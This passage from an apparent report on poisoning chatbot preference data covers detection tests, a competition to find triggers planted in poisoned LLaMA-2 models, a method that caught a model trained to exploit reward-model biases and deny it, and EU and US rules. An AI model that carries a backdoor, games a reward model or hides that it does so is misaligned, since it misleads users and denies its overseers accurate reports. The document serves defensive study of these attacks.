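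The comparison can still miss a narrow attack. Suppose the clean chatbot recommends a brand in 2% of its answers about one kind of product, and the suspect chatbot does so in 5%. The developer would need about 590 answers about that kind of product from each chatbot to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Testing 1,000 topics at the usual 5% threshold would also produce around 50 false alarms. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different chatbots, so the developer may have to train each version several times, which is expensive for a large model.

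A developer should run more tests on subjects where an attacker would gain from distorting the answers, such as companies, medicines, elections and the developer's own rivals. Asking the questions in several dialects could reveal a bias like the one Abbas and colleagues planted. Multiple-choice questions could give an early warning, since Hillel and colleagues found that poisoned ratings changed which statement a model chose before the model produced the false one unprompted. The developer should still ask open questions. If a claim appears in 1% of answers, the developer needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

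The model used to judge these tests needs training data from a separate source. Nie and colleagues compare new versions of Meta's chatbot using two preference models, one that scores single answers and one that compares two answers. They use only the first in reinforcement learning, so the second can help catch a chatbot that has learned to exploit the first. But both were trained on the same preference data, so a corrupted label could skew both in the same direction.

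None of these tests would find a secret trigger phrase. In 2024, alongside a security conference, Rando, Tramèr and other researchers held a competition to find such phrases. They had planted a different one in each of five LLaMA-2 7B models by poisoning preference data. Entrants had the models' weights and a reward model that measured how harmful the answers became.

Trying every phrase was impractical, because LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens. The leading teams narrowed the search by comparing how the five models represented each token internally, since training on a trigger had changed the representations of its tokens more than those of others. They found phrases nearly as effective as the planted ones. A real developer would seldom have several versions of a model with different backdoors to compare, and would not know that a backdoor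 existed or what it did.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) looks for bad behaviour instead of its trigger. It trains a second persona into the model to review the model's answers. The researchers tested the method on a Llama-3.3-70B model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of an imaginary reward model and to deny doing so. Before the extra training, the model never admitted that an answer was biased. Afterwards, the second persona identified 96.6% of the biased answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones.

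Half of the test answers were biased, which makes the method look more practical than it would be against a rare fault. If one answer in 1,000 were biased, a review of 100,000 answers would find about 97 of the 100 biased ones and wrongly flag roughly 4,700 others. The method might also miss a falsehood that the model has learned as an ordinary fact. To detect a backdoor, the developer would still need an answer in which the trigger had worked.

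### Staged release and going back

After testing a chatbot internally, a developer can release it to a small share of users before everyone else. Meta tested seven versions of its AI characters internally before the public launch in July 2024. It then tried each of the next eight versions on randomly selected users for seven days, and seven of those versions increased engagement. A trial like this could catch a sharp change in behaviour but would miss a falsehood that people enjoy hearing.

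A small trial may also include too few conversations about the poisoned topic. Suppose, as before, that 12,000 people a week ask about a certain company and a poisoned chatbot makes a false claim to a tenth of them. In a one-week trial on 1% of users, about 12 people would see the claim. If one in 100 people who see it reports it, there is an 11% chance that the developer receives any reports. After full release, 1,200 people would see the claim each week and about 12 would report it. Staged release therefore protects the public much better against a chatbot that insults everyone than against one that makes false claims about a single company.

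Restoring the previous version of a chatbot can stop the harm quickly, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o, even before anyone knows the cause. This only helps if the developer has kept a version from before the poisoning. The developer must also remove the corrupted data, or the next training run will bring the behaviour back. If the developer trains on recent conversations, as Meta does, the data to remove includes conversations with the faulty chatbot.

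### European rules

The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. It also covers pre-trained components, which would include a corrupted reward model downloaded by a developer. Systems that keep learning after release must limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort what they learn later.

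Article 15 did not yet apply in December 2026. Amendments signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

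A general chatbot could become high-risk if a company offered it for one of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, but not merely because people ask it about their health.

Even then, the developer would have to work out what "appropriate" protection means. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in Article 15 and in the equivalent rule for the most capable general-purpose models. Technical standards should eventually settle some of the details. When the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerned quality management.

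The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover the models behind chatbots and have applied since August 2025. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to document where their data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how they checked for unsuitable sources. They must give this documentation to the authorities on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their model is among the most capable.

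All developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment, and must mention data from users' conversations. Developers who don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But they don't have to give the proportions of different sources, and they can describe many private datasets in general terms.

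Developers of the most capable models must also protect them against cyberattacks. They can show that they do so by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to ASIS International, the code's measures against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering and running background checks on staff and contractors who can reach unreleased models. The people who drafted this part of the code expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have such duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The data checks could expose an intruder who edits stored labels, but an annotator who appears to sincerely prefer the worse answer leaves no sign of tampering.

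The July 2026 amendments also put the EU's AI Office in charge of supervising most chatbots that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. To check compliance with the Act, the office can appoint outside auditors, demand access to such a chatbot and order the company to keep relevant data. But the Act does not yet require developers of general chatbots to meet any particular standard when testing preference data for poison.

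### American rules and the poisoner's liability

In the United States, the main federal document on the subject is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists poisoning among the attacks on generative AI and gives developers and their customers shared terms for writing contracts or planning tests. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary, and no one is legally required to follow it.

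California goes further on disclosure with AB 2013, a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public to post a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. The law covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but it doesn't require developers to look for poisoned data or hire anyone to audit the data.

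All of these rules concern the company that builds the model. A competitor who poisoned that company's data would have to be prosecuted or sued under older laws, and how those laws apply to false preference labels is largely untested. They apply most clearly to an intruder who breaks into a dataset and changes the labels. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits damaging data through unauthorised access, and EU countries and the United Kingdom have similar offences.

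A paid annotator who enters false labels is harder to hold liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because entering labels is the job. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access under the Act just by using it for an improper purpose. The annotator would still probably be breaching their contract, and a rival who paid for the false labels could be sued for inducing the breach. Posing as someone else on a bought account, and collecting wages for deliberately false work, might also amount to fraud. To prove any of this, the developer would need records showing who entered each label.

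An ordinary user who submits dishonest ratings would probably break the chatbot's terms of service, but it is less clear that they would commit a crime. A company harmed by the chatbot's resulting answers might sue the poisoner for disparaging its products. The US Lanham Act allows such claims over false statements in commercial advertising or promotion, though a court would have to decide whether an answer from somebody else's chatbot counts as the poisoner's advertising.
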